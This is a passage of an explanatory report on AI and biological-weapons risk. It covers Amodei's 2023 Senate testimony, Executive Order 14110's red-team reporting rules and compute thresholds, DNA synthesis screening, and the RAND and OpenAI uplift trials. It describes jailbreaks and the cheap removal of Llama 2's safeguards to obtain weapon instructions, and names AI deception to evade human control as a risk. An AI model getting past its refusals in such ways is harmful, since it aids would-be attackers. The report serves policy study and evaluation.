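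Amodei's conclusion was reasonable as a warning, since he wrote of a "substantial risk" rather than making a prediction. It was weak as a forecast for a particular date, because a straightforward extrapolation needs a measured trend in the ability itself, and he gave the public none. Controlled trials in 2025 and 2026 later provided a better test.

### How the condition about guardrails got lost

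Amodei warned that people would be able to get dangerous help from AI unless developers built adequate guardrails, which makes guardrails the obvious remedy. If that condition is left out, the warning becomes a forecast about the technology itself, and a listener might reasonably conclude that the only remedy is to stop building or releasing such models.

Amodei left the condition out when he spoke. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he said there is a substantial risk that AI systems will supply all the missing knowledge, "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". His written text said only that this "could" widen the range of capable people. He went on to mention that Anthropic had put mitigations in its own models, and he kept the words "incompletely and unreliably". He may have omitted the condition to save time, since opening statements are short.

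His language became firmer under questioning. He had earlier spoken of a substantial risk, but he told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in two to three years". In his last answer to Hawley, he urged Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". He again made his warning conditional, saying that without something to restrain what AI systems could be used for, "we're gonna have a really bad time".

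The press relied mostly on the opening statement. In *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz of Reuters quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but cut his words about how badly they did it. Bartz also ran two of his sentences together, so that the "grave threat" no longer depended on the preceding "substantial risk." Bartz did report that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. For Fox News, Kasperowicz (2023) opened *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* by saying that AI could be just a few years from giving bad actors this capacity, without mentioning guardrails there. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) broadened the subject to weapons of mass destruction.

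Summaries by policy specialists were not always accurate. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, repeated Amodei's spoken forecast. *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, listed biological weapons under longer-term risks to humanity, although Amodei had put them in a separate, medium-term category because he thought they were closer.

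Blumenthal changed Amodei's claim more than any reporter did. He said in his opening remarks that witnesses had put the worst biological dangers two years away and that the time "may be shorter". Later he imagined a superhuman AI that might "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". That is a problem of controlling the AI, whereas Amodei had been talking about people misusing a chatbot, which refusals can at least hinder.

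### Why he put biology first, and what he asked for

Amodei also believed in the danger that Blumenthal was imagining. He had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and he listed loss of control among the long-term risks in his testimony. He considered such risks too abstract and distant to address easily through policy, and suggested that governments could prepare for them by dealing with nearer dangers first. Biological risks suited this purpose because they were both imminent and severe. He told Hawley that a government that began by testing for one danger could later add tests for others.

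This was a sensible way to build an institution, but it means the prominence of biology in his testimony doesn't reflect only how large he thought the biological risk was. From his point of view, a law requiring biological tests would have been worth having even if that risk turned out to be small.

He made three broad requests:

- The United States should secure the whole supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on company servers, and developers should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
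- New and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests during development and before release, with biology, cyberattacks and radiological materials given priority.
- The government should pay for research on how to test AI, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement.

The most far-reaching proposal was for mandatory testing. Companies had already promised to test their models under the White House commitments, but Amodei wanted legislation to require testing for all models and block the deployment of any that failed. In his spoken testimony, he proposed that outside experts and government national security specialists run some of the tests. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and wrote that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

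Amodei acknowledged that a law requiring models to pass a test would depend on a good test, and he described the science of testing as being in its infancy. He said that without good measurement the whole regulatory apparatus would be a rubber stamp. Nobody at the hearing proposed how often a model should have to refuse biological requests in order to pass, or how hard testers should try to get around its refusals.

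Russell came closest to demanding robust refusal. He wanted the government to order systems off the market if they broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Developers might argue that preventing this was too hard, he said, but "this is no excuse". A company could return its product to the market only after showing that the failure could never happen again. Taken literally, this rule might have removed GPT-4 from sale, given what the MIT students had obtained from it. Russell seemed content with that, because he thought the threat of recall would push companies to build systems they understood. Amodei agreed that regulators needed a way to recall models, since some would probably pass their tests and then turn out to be unsafe.

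### What the senators took up

The senators expressed alarm about biological attack, which Reuters' headline presented as their focus, but they spent most of their questions on other things. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about faked election material and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Josh Hawley asked about Google's investment in Anthropic, dependence on chips from Taiwan and badly paid workers in Kenya. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed similar topics in its description of his questioning.

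Blumenthal engaged most with the biological evidence. He had talked to Amodei about Anthropic's testing before the hearing, and he contrasted Anthropic, which had used leading experts, with an unnamed company that had used graduate students. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, and Amodei said they needed a very high level of expertise. But no senator asked in public how the model's help compared with what a person could find on the internet, or what the estimate of two to three years was based on. The senators believed Amodei's warning, but the transcript contains little evidence about whether he was right.

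Blumenthal concluded that the White House commitments were too vague and could not be enforced. He wanted a new regulator with real powers, and he favored independent testing and licensing for high-risk AI development.

### Who would gain from the rules

Amodei and Altman ran companies that sold AI, and they asked for rules that their competitors would also have to follow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in May, warned that regulation could be mostly for show and "just keep out the little players" because only large companies could comply. Blumenthal and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey also raised the danger of concentration in the AI industry.

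A legal requirement for biological testing, for example, would have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a company starting from nothing, because Anthropic had already spent six months learning how to do it. Limits on releasing model weights would have hurt Meta, which gave away models that competed with those Anthropic and OpenAI sold. Hawley asked Amodei about reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic, and Amodei said they sounded broadly correct.

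Altman said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and that rules should leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects. He said smaller developers would still have to meet some requirements, since a smaller model could also cause great harm. Amodei's proposals, if enacted, might have delayed his own products too. Warning the Senate that those products might soon help people commit mass murder was also an unlikely way to promote them.

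The better reply to concerns about commercial self-interest is that people without an AI company to protect wanted similar rules. Russell supported licensing and outside testing, Bengio wanted licenses and independent audits, and Matheny had suggested a regulatory framework in March. Their support helps the case for regulation much more than it helps the biological forecast. Bengio and Russell are computer scientists, and neither presented his own evidence about what a novice could do with a model. For the two-to-three-year forecast, the subcommittee relied on a company whose evidence it could not examine in public, which would have been a weakness even if the company had nothing to gain.

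### Harris, Zuckerberg and the open model

Witnesses at the July hearing had already disagreed somewhat about open-weight models. Amodei said the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", but that continuing down this path was dangerous because developers lose control of a model once they release it. He wanted Congress to challenge advocates of open release to find safeguards that were harder to circumvent. Bengio wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more large pre-trained models. Russell thought a company that released a dangerous model should share liability for the result, and compared it to a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets.

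Nobody from Meta was there to reply, but the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended the first AI Insight Forum on September 13. The forum was a series of closed meetings that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held for senators and invited guests. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who runs the Center for Humane Technology, told the meeting that his organization had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for about $800, and that the altered model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could find the same information on the internet. The public knows of the exchange only because attendees described it to reporters.

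Harris and Zuckerberg were addressing different questions. Harris had evidence that anyone with a little money could strip the refusals from an open model, and Gopal and colleagues reported the same the following month. Zuckerberg didn't dispute this, but made a claim about marginal risk. If he was right, losing the refusals mattered much less than Harris implied. Neither man is known to have offered the senators a comparison with people using only a search engine, which would have helped settle whether he was. Zuckerberg's commercial interest was as clear as Amodei's, since Meta wanted to keep releasing its models.

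### What became of the bills

The bills that dealt most directly with biology placed no requirements on AI developers. In July 2023 Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act. It would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether AI, including open models and language models, could help someone develop pathogens or biological or chemical weapons. A companion bill would have required the department to write a strategy for responding to such threats. Both would have cost little and been useful regardless of who was right about uplift, because the government would have had to look for its own evidence.

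Blumenthal and Hawley directed their proposals at AI developers. Their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have denied AI companies the legal shield that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), another law firm's summary, notes that the two senators promoted it at the July hearing as the first bipartisan Senate bill to put safeguards around AI. In September they published a broader framework, a short outline for future legislation, which proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced general-purpose models. A license would depend on testing before deployment, risk management and incident reporting. This was close to what Amodei had requested. The framework set no standard for how well a model should refuse dangerous requests, and left such details to later legislation and the new regulator.

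Congress enacted none of these proposals. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the Section 230 bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected. The bill lapsed, along with the Markey and Budd bills, when that Congress ended in January 2025.

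## What Executive Order 14110 required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It covered AI issues ranging from civil rights to hiring, and its requirements for AI developers followed promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made at the White House in July. The companies had agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks including biosecurity.

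### The briefings

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube to the White House grounds to brief officials on chatbots and biology. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. A New York Times article republished by the MIT Media Lab seems to describe the same box, but credits Kevin Esvelt with preparing it. In that account, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, packed the separate pieces into tubes, and had a colleague take them to a White House meeting on biological risks.

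The box could not show uplift because Esvelt and Casagrande were experts who could tell a good answer from a bad one, and because nobody assembled the ingredients, which is where skeptics expect a novice to fail. It did show that someone had obtained the ingredients, but that is at least as good a reason to control their sale as to control chatbots.

Casagrande described more substantial evidence to the Senate in December. Anthropic had asked his firm to test its models, so the staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes or invented answers, but got almost every question right at least some of the time and a few critical ones right nearly always. His team also put more than a dozen questions to versions that simulated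 the models of several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. He wrote that a year earlier his firm would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

Casagrande's tests measured a trend in the ability itself. Amodei's public testimony had included no such measurement, although Casagrande published no scores either. He acknowledged that his tests could not determine whether a chatbot was a better source than a search engine or a library, and he said no one had yet run a comparison large enough to settle this.

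Anthropic had hired Gryphon for its 150 hours of testing, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Casagrande's warnings, Anthropic's July post and Amodei's testimony therefore rested largely on the same work. Semafor's reporter also noticed that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the difficulties that biosecurity specialists raised. For example, Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that virologists could not reliably predict the effect of each new strain of the COVID-19 virus, even after intense study.

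### Who drafted the order, and who paid them

RAND, the research organization Jason Matheny leads, helped write the order, though accounts differ on how much. One detailed account is a hostile letter that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny in September 2024 to demand an explanation. The letter relies heavily on a December 2023 Politico article. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which contains most of the order's text on biological weapons.

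*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) was RAND testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, six weeks before the signing. Cruz claimed that the order adopted all six of its recommendations. If he was right, the White House may have taken RAND's advice, or RAND may have publicly recommended what it already knew was in the draft.

Critics cared about RAND's role mainly because of who funded it. Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, and that Matheny sat on the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI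 policy* (2026).

The Washington Examiner article concerns Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI. Matheny, who worked in the White House before he moved to RAND, had recruited him from a Georgetown University research center that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner acknowledged that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan now advises Anthropic, and in a 2026 interview reported by AlterNet he pointed to the order's "long section on bio" as a sign of how alert the Biden administration had been.

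Another group of advisers drew similar criticism. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune two weeks before the signing, relayed a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said Horizon was a separate organization and denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the conservative magazine The New American. But Horizon had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

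Open Philanthropy had also funded some of the research behind the warnings, including Gopal and colleagues' study of Llama 2. Its money probably helps explain why this danger reached the White House so quickly and with so much of the argument already worked out. The funding is much weaker evidence that the order served Anthropic's investors, because the reporting duties applied to Anthropic too. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that Open Philanthropy wanted a licensing regime that would entrench a few large companies, but the order did not create one. The White House also had its own biosecurity specialists, as many as 30 by the end of Biden's term, former officials said in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

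### Which models counted

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) placed its main duties on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. To qualify, a model also had to be very good, or easily modified to become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety.

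The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, at any stage from design to use. The other two are powerful hacking and evading human control through deception.

The drafters used the word "non-experts", which put the danger Amodei described ahead of the novel agents Altman described and the hostile states Matheny described. Models that raised those other dangers could still qualify, because the three tasks were only examples. "Substantially lowering" refers to uplift, but the order did not specify a baseline, so a developer could not tell whether to compare its model with the internet, a textbook or no help at all.

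The phrase about easy modification matters for open-weight models, whose refusals Gopal and colleagues had found cheap to remove. Under the order's definition, a company could not avoid the label by publishing a model that refused dangerous requests if anyone could cheaply remove those refusals.

A model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with "technical safeguards that attempt to prevent users from taking advantage" of the dangerous capabilities. This was sensible, since known jailbreaks could defeat the refusals of 2023. Exempting models with safeguards would have exempted nearly every commercial chatbot because of protections that an MIT class got past in an hour. But the clause also meant that a developer could not reduce its reporting duties by making its refusals more robust.

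### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from companies that were developing such a model or had shown an intent to develop one. They had to keep the government informed about:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and what physical and digital security surrounded them;
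- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

The third duty covered model refusals. The order gave "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests" as an example of what a company should describe. If testers had extracted dangerous biological information from a model and the company had then trained the model to refuse such requests, the company would have to report both the test results and the training to the government. The section did not require the company to publish these reports.

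The order would eventually require companies to report results from tests based on guidance from NIST, the federal measurement agency, which had 270 days to write it. A temporary rule covered the intervening six months or so. Until NIST finished, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects. The first was whether the model made it easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The other three were finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

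The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its list of red-team results that companies had to report mentions only biological ones. A company preparing its first report could have inferred that officials gave biological weapons priority over the other three.

The temporary rule covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no biological tests had no results to report. Strictly read, the rule gave companies a small reason not to test thoroughly, because a thorough search would find more dangerous answers to report to the government. The July commitments partly filled this gap, because the seven signatories had already promised to test. Under the permanent rule, companies would report on tests that followed NIST's guidance. This seems to assume that they would run some tests,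 but the order never explicitly required it.

The order didn't specify whether companies should test the public product or a version without safeguards. If one company tested the first and another tested the second, an official could not have told from their reports which company's model had more robust refusals.

### Why a law about wartime production

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting a president require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders. It also lets the government demand information from industry so that officials know what the country can produce. The order relied on this second power and, consistent with a law about supply, stated that its purpose was to ensure and verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

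The Defense Production Act was an imperfect basis for requiring companies to report safety test results to the government. Congress wrote the act to keep factories supplying the military, and the results of a chatbot's biology tests are very different from an inventory of steel. But advanced AI had obvious military uses, and the act's idea of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which the order also mentioned.

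The law Biden relied on helps explain why the order required reports. It gave him the power to collect information, which supports requiring developers to hand over test results much more naturally than requiring models to refuse some proportion of dangerous requests or banning the sale of models that fail to. Biden would probably have needed a new law to impose either of those rules, and Congress had not passed one.

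### The thresholds in numbers

Experts disagreed about whether a model could seriously lower the barrier to biological weapons, so a company could not tell from the definition alone whether it had to report. The order told the secretary of commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the secretary set them, the order used thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

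A common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 arises because a model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a text model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23

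The largest Llama 2 model fell short of the general threshold by a factor of about 119. To exceed the threshold at the same size, Meta would have had to train it on about 238 trillion tokens.

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their leading models, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. The temporary rule therefore probably did not cover any of the chatbots that had alarmed people in 2023. The drafters were aiming at the next generation, in line with the warnings they had heard from Amodei and Casagrande that the serious danger lay in future models.

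The lower threshold could already catch an existing model. In 2023, the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which in this case represent the building blocks of proteins. The same formula gives

6 × (10^11) × (10^12) = 6 × 10^23

or six times the biological threshold. It used less compute than Llama 2, but it was over its line and Llama 2 was far below its own. Commerce would have had trouble enforcing an American reporting duty on a developer in China, but an American company that built the same model would have had to report it.

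The order does not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower. One plausible reason is that biological models were much smaller than the leading chatbots, so a single threshold would have missed all of them. Another is that Sandbrink and others thought design tools might make the worst attacks worse, which would justify monitoring them at a smaller scale. Biological models also fit the order's definition poorly, because many had fewer than tens of billions of parameters and did only one kind of task. The temporary rule avoided this problem by applying to "any model" above the threshold.

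The lower threshold did not cover a language model trained on scientific papers, even every virology paper ever published, because papers are text rather than sequence data. Such a model was subject to the general threshold.

Compute was a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins and an official can check it without a biology test, and nobody had yet agreed on such a test. But a fixed compute threshold would become outdated as training methods improved. If training algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, as Amodei had estimated, a developer in late 2026 could use about 1.25 × 10^25 operations to achieve what had taken 10^26 in 2023. The order therefore called for regular updates to the conditions.

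The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, and it applied only to machines in one data center with very fast connections. At full capacity, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs use only part of that capacity, so about a month is more realistic. Commerce would therefore have learned where someone could train a reportable model, even if the owner had not announced plans to train one.

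### No standard of refusal

These provisions did not require developers to make their models refuse any request. The order did not set a maximum rate of dangerous answers or a minimum effort that testers should make to jailbreak a model. A company could have reported that its model gave beginners excellent help with biological weapons, described weak mitigations, and released the model without breaking the reporting rule, though the government would presumably have contacted the company.

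The order came closest to requiring robust refusal in its opening statement of principles, where Biden wrote that testing would help to ensure AI systems were "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications". This wording covers both jailbreaking a chatbot and retraining an open-weight model. But the order set no measure of this resilience and obliged no one to achieve it.

The order's safety provisions mention guardrails only as work for federal agencies. The secretary of energy was to build tools for testing whether models could produce biological, chemical and nuclear threats, and to "develop model guardrails that reduce such risks". The secretary of homeland security was to report to the president on which models posed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks and recommend how to regulate their training, deployment, publication or use, including any requirements for guardrails.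 That report might eventually have led to a binding standard for what models must refuse to do.

Some accounts made the order sound much stricter than it was. RAND wrote in its January 2024 report on its chatbot trial that companies had to ensure that their tools could not produce such weapons. The mistake is surprising because RAND had helped draft the order, although different people may have written the report. The White House had encouraged this reading by promising in a fact sheet that the measures would ensure AI systems were safe before companies made them public. Knowing a test result can help make a product safer, but it does not ensure that the product is safe. Semafor was closer to the text when it wrote that the order told the federal government to create guardrails.

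Cruz exaggerated in a different way, calling section 4 a plan "to control speech" and saying that companies would have to report how well they conformed to NIST's "woke" standards. His claim had some basis, since the order's general definition of red-teaming mentions "discriminatory outputs" alongside other flaws. But the tests that companies initially had to report concerned weapons, hacking, influence over events and self-replication, and the reporting section gave officials no power to change a model's answers.

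The order could still influence safeguards indirectly. A company that knew officials would read its biological test results had a reason to improve them before submitting them, especially if it expected binding rules later. That incentive would have been strongest for the few companies planning to train models with more than 10^26 operations. Most of them had already promised to run such tests, so it is difficult to tell how much the order changed what they did.

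### Screening DNA orders

Section 4.4 dealt with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Besides the homeland security report, it required the secretary of defense to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI might increase or reduce biological risks. The study also had to consider whether the government's pathogen data could be dangerous as training material. Analysts at CSET, the Georgetown center where Buchanan had worked, noted that biological weapons also came up in the order's provisions on testing, reporting and federal data. They took this as a sign that the White House considered biology a major concern for AI safety.

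The executive order's most concrete biological measure concerned the screening of synthetic DNA orders and did not regulate AI. Papers by Sandbrink and by Soice and colleagues had recommended such screening. The executive order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for checking both customers and the sequences they ordered, and told NIST to work with the industry on technical specifications. The Department of Homeland Security was to test the screening for weaknesses and report on it every year.

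Screening DNA orders complements chatbot refusals because someone who gets past the refusals may still have to buy DNA. Screening also lets legitimate researchers ask a chatbot about pathogens, which refusals may prevent.

The order could only "encourage" suppliers to adopt the framework, but it put pressure on them through their customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require funding recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. This condition worked around a gap in the law. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains, the United States has no single federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the program that controls certain listed pathogens and toxins. A purchaser with private money could still use a supplier that screened nothing, and the order let suppliers show compliance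 with a simple attestation.

Another weakness of comparing synthesis orders with a list is that it works best when the dangerous sequence, or something close to it, is already listed. A design tool of the kind the lower compute threshold was meant to catch might propose a sequence that does the same harm but looks different. The executive order called for "ongoing identification" of sequences that could threaten national security, which would help with newly recognized hazards but less with a sequence that nobody had seen before.

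The funding condition outlasted the order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that Trump's Executive Order 14292 renewed the condition, and that his administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcing it rather than relying on voluntary attestation. Advocates were still sending letters supporting DNA screening in June 2026, according to the biodefense newsletter *Five Things* (2026).

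## The first comparisons with the internet, January 2024

Executive Order 14110 covered models that could substantially lower the barrier to biological weapons for non-experts, but it gave no baseline for measuring this. In late January 2024, about a week apart, RAND and OpenAI published trials that used internet access as the baseline. Each trial gave some participants internet access and others internet access plus a language model, then had experts score their work. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model.

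RAND tested models available in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from June of that year, so the scores do not apply to the models on sale in 2026.

RAND had released preliminary findings on October 16, 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, AI could generate concerning text, but whether that would help an attacker was a question for future research. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in a post quoted by DailyAI that a chatbot might save a little time over a search engine, but the user would still have to do the hard laboratory work. The two January trials tested his comparison with search engines but included no laboratory work.

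### RAND's twelve teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone used to language models. The four fictional scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model called LLM A, and one also had LLM B. RAND assigned access at random and did not identify the models. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan.

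Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan alone, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored it again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This penalizes lopsided plans. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives √(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37, while an ordinary average would have given 2.88. The viability scores were:

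| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 of the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND counted as satisfactory.

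The strongest sign of a benefit was in operational planning, where the LLM A teams averaged 3.94 and the internet-only teams averaged 3.06 (p = 0.14). But the LLM A teams did worse than the internet-only teams in biology, so the planning difference looks more like chance than help from the model.

Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a model. In scenario 4, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and got the lowest score. Both models look helpful in that scenario at least partly because the comparison team did badly.

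RAND also ran two extra teams with relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had access to a model, and they finished last and third from last among all 15 teams. Of the teams in the trial, they most resembled the unskilled attackers in Amodei's warning, but RAND had no similar team with the internet alone, so nobody can tell whether the models helped them. A third extra team, skilled at jailbreaking, had the highest score, 5.24, which RAND credited to the team's diligent reading of the scientific literature rather than to the model.

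### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. A random half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants worked individually, in supervised sessions of up to five hours, on five research tasks that covered the stages of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, which had also tested Anthropic's models, wrote the tasks. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that no one could combine the answers into a usable plan.

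Expert graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary detail), and innovation (whether it found new approaches). OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. OpenAI also cautioned that completeness might have risen partly because language models write long answers, while someone searching the web may not write down every detail they find.

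GPT-4 had no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. In March 2023, OpenAI's testers had reported that the model could save hours of research, but tasks that took only 20 to 30 minutes could hardly show such a saving.

A participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in that part of the task, since a real attempt would have failed there. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) pointed out that someone who made one early mistake and got the rest right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The scores reasonably measure whether a person could have finished a task, but they may not show how close the person came.

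### How refusals affected the results

LLM A refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to search engines. One team told RAND that it "was hard to even use as a research assistant". RAND's result for LLM A therefore applies to a model with its refusals on. Those refusals may have kept useful knowledge from the teams, or the model may have had little useful knowledge, which would mean the safeguards were hardly needed.

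LLM B was more willing to discuss an attack, and one team said they could "easily get around its safeguards". Yet the LLM B teams had the lowest average score, and several complained about the time they spent checking its answers. If refusals had been hiding a large benefit, some of it should probably have appeared in the scores of teams using the more permissive model. This comparison is only suggestive, because there were four teams per model and the models may have differed in other ways. RAND did not test any model with its safeguards removed.

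The LLM B team in scenario 1 was pleased with the model and told RAND it had found the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12. This is a reason for caution about the 2023 Llama 2 hackathon, where nearly all the participants rated the altered model much more helpful than the original.

To reduce refusals, OpenAI gave its experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The experts used it at a secure site, where staff took their phones. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', though these counts include a few technical errors.

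The experts' accuracy improved about three and a half times as much as the students', but the experts also used an unrestricted version of the model. The trial can't show whether they improved more because they knew what to ask or because their model always answered. OpenAI could have tested this by giving some students the unrestricted version, but it limited that version to the vetted experts for security reasons.

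Because of that decision, the study did not test beginners using a model that does not refuse, the combination that mattered most to the warnings of 2023. An open-weight model with its safeguards trained away would give beginners such a model. OpenAI's students also weren't quite beginners. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI acknowledged that they were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

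### How large a benefit the trials could have missed

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% threshold for significance. For a comparison of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

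where the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within a group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power.

OpenAI had 25 people in each arm, which gives

2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.8

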